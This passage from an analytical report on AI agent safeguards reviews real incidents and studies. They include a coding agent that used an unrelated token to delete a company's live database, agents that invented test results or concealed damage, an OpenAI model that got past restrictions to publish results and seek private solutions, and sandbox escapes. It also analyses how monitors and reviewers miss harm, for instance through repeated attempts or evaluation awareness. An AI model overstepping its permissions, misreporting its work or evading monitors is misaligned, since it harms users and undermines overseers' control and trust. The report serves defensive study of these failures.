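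The controlled ablations in EvoSafeHarness remove parts of the search rather than individual safeguards. One removed a reviewer that rejects rules tied to particular file names or phrases in the test cases. The resulting harnesses scored as well or better on the cases used for the search, but on unseen cases their combined score (tasks completed minus successful attacks) was about 20 points lower on average. Each comparison rests on a single search, but one would expect this pattern if the safeguards were partly fitted to the search cases.

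The search also discarded safeguards. In a harness for customer-service work at a telephone company, it dropped a general safety policy that had stopped no attacks beyond those the more specific checks already stopped. The policy had lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by ten percentage points, but each test had so few of these tasks that the difference is three at most.

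## Public reports of lost and leaked files, and a file system with undo

Most of the tests described so far took place in prepared environments, where nobody lost anything when an agent deleted a database, but public reports describe real losses. In one well-documented case, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The deletion also erased the backups.

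### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

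To do so, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. One request, which took nine seconds, deleted the volume that held the live database and the backups.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Railway recovered the missing data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

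Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's in two important places.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token could do anything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access and the setup did not make the choice obvious |
| Confirmation | The service asked for none | Agrees, and adds that the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours |
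| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Off-site copies existed, and the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable |

Some later accounts still describe the situation as it was over that first weekend. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says the database was restored from the old backup, and the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database does mention the recovery. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* adds that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing, which is not in Crane's own post.

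Many headlines featured the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Its answer is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents tend to appease the user.

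The rule that the agent quoted as one it had broken also fits the case poorly, because it prohibits destructive commands in git, a version control program, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Crane says the project had its own safety rules too. But all of these rules were instructions to the model, and Crane concludes that such instructions cannot be the only layer of safety.

### What other safeguards would probably have changed

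A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Crane probably could not have created one. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but Crane says no token could be limited to one kind of operation. If the live domains and the live database belonged to the same project, an agent with a token limited to that project could still have deleted the database.

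Crane also wants the service to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests, as one option, typing the volume's name, but that might not be enough because an agent could look it up. A text message warning that someone was about to delete the live database would probably have worked. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands, but this message would have been rare and hard to mistake for a routine request.

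With a delay before deletion, Crane would have had to do even less. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and could have cancelled it under the 48-hour window that already applied to deletions on Railway's website. Railway has since extended that window to deletion requests from programs.

A sandbox might not have prevented the deletion. The agent sent its request over the network and the deletion happened on Railway's computers, so limits on local files would not have stopped it. Limits on network addresses would have, unless someone had approved Railway's address, which is quite likely when the test system runs there. A sandbox could also have hidden the token from the agent, but in one of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, Cursor's sandbox let the agent read the whole disk.

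Separate backups would have limited the loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Railway's *Backups* offers daily copies, so with copies kept elsewhere PocketOS need not have lost more than about a day of bookings. Railway's off-site copies probably saved the data, although Abdelwahab does not say so explicitly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and until it could, the copies did not help PocketOS's customers.

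### How 290 reports were sorted

These are guesses about one case, made knowing how it ended. Zhong and colleagues looked for patterns in 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, before the PocketOS deletion. They took 205 from GitHub issues, which are public bug reports on a code-sharing site. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

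Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone. Some of those 83 are feature requests or complaints that an agent asks for approval too often.

The researchers read 100 reports to define their labels for damage and causes. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have more than one cause label.

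| Contributing cause | Reports | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Its safeguards failed (147) |
| Model | 168 (58%) | Its action did not match what the user wanted (130) |
| User review | 105 (36%) | The user had approved all actions in advance (80) |

The three counts add up to 491, so at least 101 reports must involve more than one of these causes. The exact numbers depend on judgement. In an earlier version of the study, Zhong and colleagues attributed 226 of the same 290 reports partly to the harness, rather than 218.

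The table does not show that harnesses do more harm than models. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, one can nearly always blame the harness too, for not stopping it. And a report of a flaw in a permission system counts against the harness even if no model ever did anything wrong.

Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 reports. In 76, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive, and in 50 it understood the task but went beyond its scope. Ordinary mistakes and overreach may be less dominant in reality than in these reports, because people may not notice, and so not report, that an attacker has copied their password.

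### Rules, filters and sandboxes that failed

In 77 reports, a permission rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell, which can run any program. The harness carries out each built-in operation itself, so it can check which file the agent requests. But it passes shell commands to another program and does not control which files that program opens.

To close this gap, harnesses use filters that compare each command with a list of patterns. Zhong and colleagues found about 120 built-in rules each in Codex and GitHub's Copilot, and roughly 150 in Claude Code. Filters still failed in 52 reports, because they match a command's wording rather than its effect, and many different commands can delete a file.

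The same weakness makes filters annoying to use. Codex sometimes wraps a simple edit in a long script, up to 330 characters in the researchers' tests. If the user clicks "don't ask again", the saved rule may allow far too much, or it may match only that exact script, which the agent will never write again.

A sandbox does limit what an agent can do, but 41 reports describe sandboxes that didn't suit the work. Some were too loose, because an agent can still delete anything it is allowed to write to and leak anything it is allowed to read. Others blocked test suites, builds or access to a graphics processor, which is why some users turn them off.

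Users switch off other protections too. One Cursor user turned off its protection against deletions so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Whoever set that protection could hardly have predicted which deletions the user would want. Zhong and colleagues count 130 reports in which a fixed policy was too permissive or too strict for the task.

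### What a collection of incidents can prove

The collection is good evidence that these failures happen and shows what kinds of damage they cause. Of the 207 reports that describe harm or a working attack, 44% involve overwritten files, 39% deleted files and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project folder. A perfect sandbox around that folder would not have prevented the damage in the other 58%.

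Agents did not reliably report the damage they caused. In cases where the agent's reaction is known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% made false claims, such as inventing test results. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, but 10% found out later and 8% not at all.

Zhong and colleagues could tell how recoverable the damage was in 180 of the 207 reports. In 40% of these, some or all of the loss was permanent. The share across all 207 would be 35% if none of the 27 unclear cases involved permanent loss, and 48% if all of them did. The classification can also depend on the date of the report. PocketOS would have counted as a permanent loss of three months' data on the Saturday, but as a full recovery on the Monday.

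Even so, the collection probably contains too many serious cases, because people who get their files back in a minute have little reason to write about it. The chance that damage by an agent will be permanent is therefore probably lower than 40%.

The collection also can't be used to estimate how often agents do harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. For the same reason, it can't be used to compare products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users or longer sessions. The search also relied heavily on GitHub, while many of Cursor's users complain on the company's own forum.

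The reports also cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because they include almost no cases where a safeguard prevented harm. Few people would bother to report one. In one of the 290 reports, a user did describe such a case: they asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the approval prompt prevented the deletion.

Reports of large losses have continued since the study ended. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such accidents still happen despite newer models and safeguards, but we cannot tell from a news story whether they have become rarer per session.

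### Staged changes, snapshots and questions about files

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the safeguard from the command to the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Every program has to go through it to read or change files, so it can detect what a command does to them. Their file system, YoloFS, runs on Linux and has three main parts.

The first is staging, which means that when an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had been made. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of all the changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files, a decision the agent cannot make.

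YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can find out what went wrong, and the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake.

YoloFS takes snapshots without copying the whole disk each time. For each changed path, it keeps a table entry showing whether the current content is in a staged copy or an original file, or whether the agent has deleted it. A log lists the changes in order, and a snapshot is a marker in that log. In the researchers' tests, ordinary file operations did not slow down as snapshots accumulated.

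Undo can't help once an agent has read a secret, so the third part controls access in advance. If a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or set a rule for the file or its folder, and can change the rule at any time. If nobody answers, YoloFS eventually denies access.

Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component. The build command looks routine, so a normal approval prompt would give the user no reason to refuse it. With YoloFS, the build starts, but when the component tries to read the user's private login key, YoloFS prompts the user, who can refuse access. YoloFS only stages the changes the component makes to files. The agent sees the list of changes, goes back one snapshot and tries a different component.

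Existing forms of undo cover much less. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot track changes made with their built-in tools but miss those made through the shell. In the earlier version of the study, shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage. Git helps only with files that someone has told it to track, and an agent can delete git's own history.

### Tests with hidden damage

To test YoloFS, the researchers wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks or tidies code, also did hidden damage. In some projects the harmful code was visible in a short script, and in others it was inside a program without readable source code. The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it.

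| | Agent reversed the damage | Decision left to the user | Damage done | Command not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The eight corrections are the most interesting result, because the model was the same and nobody had told it to look for damage. A list of effects was enough for the agent to review its own work fairly well. In one task, a command for checking code deleted two files. Claude noted that this was unusual for such a tool and reverted to the snapshot.

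In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a script for publishing a project had deleted the source folder, and Claude took this for normal behaviour. The files were still staged, so the user could have rejected the deletion.

YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts the damage as caught in all 11 tasks with YoloFS and in none with Codex. This is generous to YoloFS, because in its three remaining cases a person still has to spot the problem, as they do when Codex asks for permission to leave its sandbox. YoloFS does give that person better information, since its list shows the deleted folder while Codex's prompt shows only the command. But nobody tested how carefully users read the list, and people who approve prompts by habit may also approve the listed changes.

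Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. Even for tasks just like these, 8 successes in 11 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. All of the projects had 41 lines of code or fewer, so a missing file was easy to notice. A build in a large project may change thousands of files, which would make one wrong deletion much harder to notice.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

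| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half without reducing the work done, which few of the defences against prompt injection managed. But it did no better than Codex, which also lets agents work freely inside the project. The count of interruptions also leaves out the review at the end of a session, which is quick for a single copied file but could be the user's longest task after an agent has worked for a day.

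### What undo cannot repair

About five in six of the damaging reports involve overwritten or deleted files, which a complete record of changes could in principle restore. But someone has to notice the damage before accepting the changes, and a tenth of users found it only later. By then, undoing the changes may also mean losing good work done since.

The remaining sixth are leaks, which nothing can undo. YoloFS can only prompt the user for permission before the agent reads the file, and once the user grants it, YoloFS does not control where the contents go.

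YoloFS also cannot control changes on other companies' computers, so it could not have restored PocketOS's database. It might have asked Crane before the agent read the token, but only if the file containing the token was somewhere the rules did not already allow the agent to read. Railway's 48-hour delay is the nearest equivalent of staging for a remote database, and each online service has to build its own.

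## A long-running model withdrawn and returned with new monitoring at OpenAI

An agent that publishes something can't take it back once other people have copied it. OpenAI had this problem with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The company suspended staff access, added a monitor and other safeguards, and later restored limited access. OpenAI also retrained the model, so its account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the monitor.

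### From limited use to withdrawal and back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led to the suspension. The first involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions are to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model found a real improvement, followed the contest's instructions and submitted it on GitHub.

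In the second incident, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. In both incidents, the model got past restrictions that should have stopped it.

Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the same restriction, but this one kept trying for an hour. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a rival company's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI lost little more than a research idea, though a model this persistent could just as easily have published something confidential.

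OpenAI's tests before the model's internal release had not captured this behaviour. Tests built for shorter tasks may miss it, because a model has to run for a long time before its persistence becomes a problem.

After suspending access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to behave better on long tasks, partly by improving its recall of instructions, which had weakened as sessions grew longer. It also added a monitor and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access after reviewing the results. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after the model's return, the company reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards during that time.

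Suspending the model is the safeguard with the most certain effect, because a model that nobody can use attempts no actions, which makes N zero in the formula for expected harm. But a suspended model also does no work, so OpenAI needed a less drastic safeguard.

### When each step looks acceptable

Action-level reviewers such as auto mode check one proposed action at a time, so they are poorly suited to catching harm that comes from a combination of steps, such as the auditor's report built from raw invoices in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

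Repeated attempts also help a model get past a reviewer, just as they help an attacker. If a reviewer wrongly allows 10% of independent attempts at a forbidden result, a model that makes up to 20 attempts gets through 88% of the time. If the harness ended the session after three refusals, the model would get through 27% of the time.

The counters in Claude Code and Codex work roughly this way, but they count refusals regardless of what the agent was trying to do. Three refused attempts to run unrelated, harmless commands count the same as three refused attempts to reach one forbidden file.

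OpenAI's monitor reads the whole trajectory, the sequence of the model's actions so far, for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI does not say whether the monitor also reads the model's written reasoning. Reading it would have helped in the incident with the private solutions, because the model stated both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around a check.

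A pause only gives a person time to decide, so the protection depends on how many bad sessions the monitor flags and how often users then stop them. In Yan's experiment, people refused only 54% of the overreach that an automatic reviewer passed to them. If OpenAI's monitor flagged 90% of bad sessions and users stopped those at the same rate, they would stop about 49% of all bad sessions. OpenAI's staff should do better than Yan's participants, since they know the work and can inspect the whole session, but the company gives no figures on what they decided.

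A monitor also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long session. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per check and 200 independent checks, 55% of harmless sessions would be paused at least once. Users who see that many false alarms may start to click "continue" by habit. OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

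### What the replay can establish

OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions in the replay than before, and that those they missed were all low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI described the set of situations as small and did not publish its size or any rates.

The choice of situations also favours the new safeguards. All the situations came from environments where the model had misbehaved, probably including many where the old safeguards had failed, so almost any new safeguard would look better on them. Apollo's retest of auto mode showed that a stronger reviewer can miss attacks that the old one caught, and the replay set would contain few such cases. OpenAI had also used observed failures to develop its tests and safeguards, so the replay may not show how well the safeguards handle unfamiliar behaviour.

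Replays do not repeat exactly either, as OpenAI notes, because the model's choices are partly random and the company could not reconstruct each environment perfectly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs in each of 20 situations, and testers choose one run with misbehaviour from each situation. If they replay all 20 with nothing changed, they should expect only about six cases of misbehaviour. A fall in the number of bad outcomes would therefore prove little. The share of bad actions caught is a better measure, but it would be based only on the bad actions the model attempted in the replays, which could be few.

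The severity ratings are open to question too. OpenAI describes three of the missed actions:

- The model started another copy of Codex with fewer restrictions than the task required.
- After noticing that a resource was missing, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before running.

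The second and third actions did little damage partly because they failed. Although the command timed out, we can't tell how much harm it could have done, because OpenAI does not say what else was running on that machine. If access controls kept the model out of other employees' machines, then those controls, rather than the monitor, prevented harm there.

Even if every rating is right, a few minor misses cannot rule out serious ones. If the monitor had missed ten independent actions, all of them minor, the true share of serious actions among its misses could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

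### Separating the monitor from the training

OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards around it at about the same time. To learn what each change contributed, the company would need to compare the old and retrained models, each with and without the monitor. The table gives invented numbers of serious incidents per 10,000 sessions.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 |
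| Retrained model | 4 | 1 |

A before-and-after comparison would show only that incidents fell from 40 to 1. In this example, the monitor stops three quarters of the incidents with either model, which is 30 with the old model but only three with the retrained one. Someone would therefore credit the monitor with 30 of the 39 prevented incidents if they added it before retraining the model, but with only three if they added it afterward.

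The bottom row matters most to a company deciding whether to keep the monitor. If the retrained model caused one incident per 10,000 sessions even without the monitor, the monitor would add nothing, but the before-and-after figures would be the same. OpenAI does not say which version of the model it used in the replay, so the replay cannot fill in one of the missing cells.

OpenAI could estimate some of this without putting real systems at risk. It could run the monitor on recordings of the old model's sessions, which would avoid imperfect replays. This would show what the monitor flags, but not how the model or user would have responded to a pause. To estimate the rest, OpenAI could run both models several times in isolated copies of the same environments. Those tests would need to include incidents it hadn't used to build the monitor, as well as ordinary sessions to measure false alarms.

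### How much a change of model can do

Tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026 show how much the outcome can depend on the model itself. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also describes a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

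Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary less than a tenth as often as the older Mythos 5. If a reviewer with a 17% miss rate checked every crossing in this test, the rate would fall from 39% to 6.6% with Mythos 5 and from 3.1% to 0.5% with Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 without the reviewer would still cross the boundary less often than Mythos 5 with it. Per hundred scenarios, the reviewer would prevent about 32 crossings by Mythos 5 and fewer than three by Mythos 5.2.

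The 17% comes from a different kind of test, and a weakened sandbox gives a model more opportunities to cross a boundary than a sound one does. These percentages therefore don't show how often either model would cross a boundary in ordinary use.

However, the older model also behaved this way outside artificial settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet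 access as standard in these tests. A network restriction can clearly make a model like this much safer.

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better in the weakened sandbox because it suspected a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read its models' internal activity to look for cases where awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

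A rough calculation gives some idea of how much it could matter. If awareness stops the model from crossing the boundary in a share A of scenarios, and the overall rate is 3.1%, the rate in the remaining scenarios is:

**3.1% ÷ (1 − A)**

If A were 43%, the model would cross the boundary in 5.4% of the other scenarios, still far below 39%. For awareness to explain the whole improvement, A would have to be about 92%, which seems high. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, but considering the possibility is much weaker than changing course because of it. Opus 5.5 also did about as well in the sandbox with a lower awareness score, so most of the improvement is probably real.

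### The September pause and the containment that followed

OpenAI still relies heavily on containment during training, when models may not yet have learned to behave well. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training task that was supposed to run without live internet access reached a public online service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

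The first assumption was wrong, but the second held in this case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors detected the model's access. One safeguard caught what another had missed, though a single detected incident does not show how many went undetected.

OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, links the decision to separate incidents in the summer, when OpenAI agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. The company had disclosed those incidents only hours before announcing the pause, but its own report attributes the pause to the failure of the internet restrictions.

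This was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. After that halt, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must then pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

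OpenAI designed the containment it has introduced since September on the assumption that individual barriers will fail. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training models offline and using the company's strongest models to search for ways out of the training environments. The models found some that human designers had evidently overlooked. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the wider system. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output from the most capable research models also stops if that control becomes unavailable. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

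Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to stop some kinds of harm but not others. The model that submitted its contest result had spent an hour getting past the restrictions, which leaves plenty of time for a monitor to detect this and a central control to act. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so monitoring a trajectory cannot replace a check before each destructive action or a way to undo it.

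The restrictions also loosen once a model has passed a safety review, when OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. The network barrier used during training is then gone, so safety depends more on the model's behaviour and the monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation.

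### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor that reads only actions and written reasoning works best when the model writes down what it intends, as OpenAI's long-running model did, but models may not always do so. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

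Some monitors therefore read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a system at OpenAI in which classifiers check internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and automated investigators then examine the full sequence of events.

Another approach translates the numbers into sentences. In a method introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model turns an activation h into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct h from that text alone. Training reduces the difference between:

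**h and R(V(h))**

V is the copy that writes the description, and R is the copy that reconstructs the activation. If R can reconstruct the activation accurately, the description must contain much of the information in it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true or easy to understand, so a description could be wrong in some details and still help R rebuild the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, which is practical in an audit but harder when a monitor has to decide within seconds whether to pause an agent.

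Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They could still improve safety as a second monitor, because they may detect intentions that never appear in the text. The size of the improvement depends on how often they detect problems that a monitor reading the actions and written reasoning misses.

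## Production data and the trials that would improve on it

Companies that run agents could use their records of ordinary work to check whether a safeguard reduces harm outside tests. Anthropic published such a comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

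### How Anthropic graded the sessions

The sessions date from May and June 2026. A model scored each one from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures cover harmful actions with a severity of 7 or more that users had not explicitly requested. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

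It does not report the number of sessions. Chance could hardly explain the gap if there were 1,000 sessions in each mode, but it easily could if there were only 100, with about six harmful sessions in one mode and two in the other.

All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic's data policy lets individual subscribers choose whether to share and excludes business customers unless they opt in. The comparison therefore probably includes few of the businesses whose live databases an agent could damage.

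The grading may also favour auto mode. In manual mode, a user who wants a table deleted can approve the command. In auto mode, the reviewer will often block the command until the user explicitly asks for the deletion. A grader looking for an explicit request might find one only in the auto mode session, and so count only the manual deletion as unintended harm. Anthropic doesn't say how the grader treated approvals.

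A model that grades sessions may also miss harm that the model reviewing the actions missed. In Yang's tests, one model judge missed about half of the dangerous actions that another had missed. If the grader missed half of the serious harm in auto mode sessions but only a tenth in manual ones, the true rates would be 4.8% in auto mode and 7.0% in manual mode.

### How the gap could arise without any protection

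Users choose their mode, and some choose it by task. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code himself. These habits are sensible, but they put the riskiest work in manual mode. The following invented example shows how that could affect the figures.

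| Flagged sessions | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Production work | 590, of which 59 harmful | 160, of which 16 harmful |
| Other work | 410, of which 4 harmful | 840, of which 8 harmful |
| All work | 1,000, of which 63 harmful (6.3%) | 1,000, of which 24 harmful (2.4%) |

Production work goes wrong in 10% of sessions and other work in about 1%, whichever mode the user chooses. Auto mode prevents none of these failures, but the totals match Anthropic's.

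The mix of work differs a lot between the two columns. An agent can delete live data only if it has access to it, so serious harm may be almost impossible in most sessions without that access. If so, manual sessions would only need to involve production work 2.6 times as often as auto mode sessions to produce the whole gap.

The flagging could produce the same gap, even if users did identical work in both modes:

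| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 937 | 2,562 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode could cause more harmless sessions to be flagged, which would lower the share of flagged sessions that are harmful. This would happen if a block by the reviewer could trigger a flag, because each false alarm might then add a harmless session. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag. Its *Is my data used for model training?* mentions safety review in connection with enforcing the company's usage policy, so the flags may be aimed more at misuse by people than at accidents by agents.

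The models may also have differed. Auto mode does not support older models such as Sonnet 4.5, so manual sessions may have included more models that attempt dangerous actions. Auto mode also reached the Pro plan only between 18 and 22 May, partway through the comparison, so its first users there had just chosen to try a new feature. Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers give their agents varies much more between developers than between activities. If cautious people tend to stay in manual mode, the comparison could understate a real benefit of auto mode.

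### What would count against these explanations

Anthropic could test for dilution by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions for harm, then reporting harm as a share of all sessions. It could test for selection by comparing sessions in which the same people did the same kind of work with the same model. If a gap remained after both tests, it would be much harder to dismiss.

If manual mode looks worse only because people use it for production work, the gap should shrink for minor damage to local files. Anthropic states that the gap held at every severity level, which is some evidence against this explanation, unless the counts for lower levels also included the severe cases. It is not evidence against dilution, which would lower the rate by the same proportion at every level.

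Another useful test is to look for a benefit where the safeguard cannot have provided one. *Convenience or safety system?* applied this test to Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which helps drivers steer and keep their distance. Cars with the system had lower crash rates, but the rates were also 31% lower on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have used it. The cars with the system also generally had better headlights. IIHS (2024), an American road safety institute funded by insurers, concluded that there is little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

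In auto mode, the reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so these edits are the equivalent of a slow road. If unwanted harm from them were also about 60% lower in auto mode sessions, the reviewer could not have caused the difference.

A real effect is still plausible, because testers in the planted-command experiment let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode, a much larger difference than the 2.6-fold gap between real sessions. The comparison of real sessions also leaves out what may be auto mode's clearest benefit, to users who would otherwise have switched off every check. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards doing that.

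### More work and more exposure

Suppose auto mode causes the entire gap and the gap applies to all sessions, so that auto mode cuts serious harm per session by 62%. Total harm would still depend on how many sessions people run. Business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. If their number of sessions grew by the same percentage, total harm would fall to about 48% of its old level instead of 38%, still a large reduction.

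Pull requests count only finished work, though, and agents may do much more than that. Zhou often runs three or four auto mode sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which produced three pull requests. For someone who went from one session at a time to four, total harm would be about 50% higher, even though each session was much safer.

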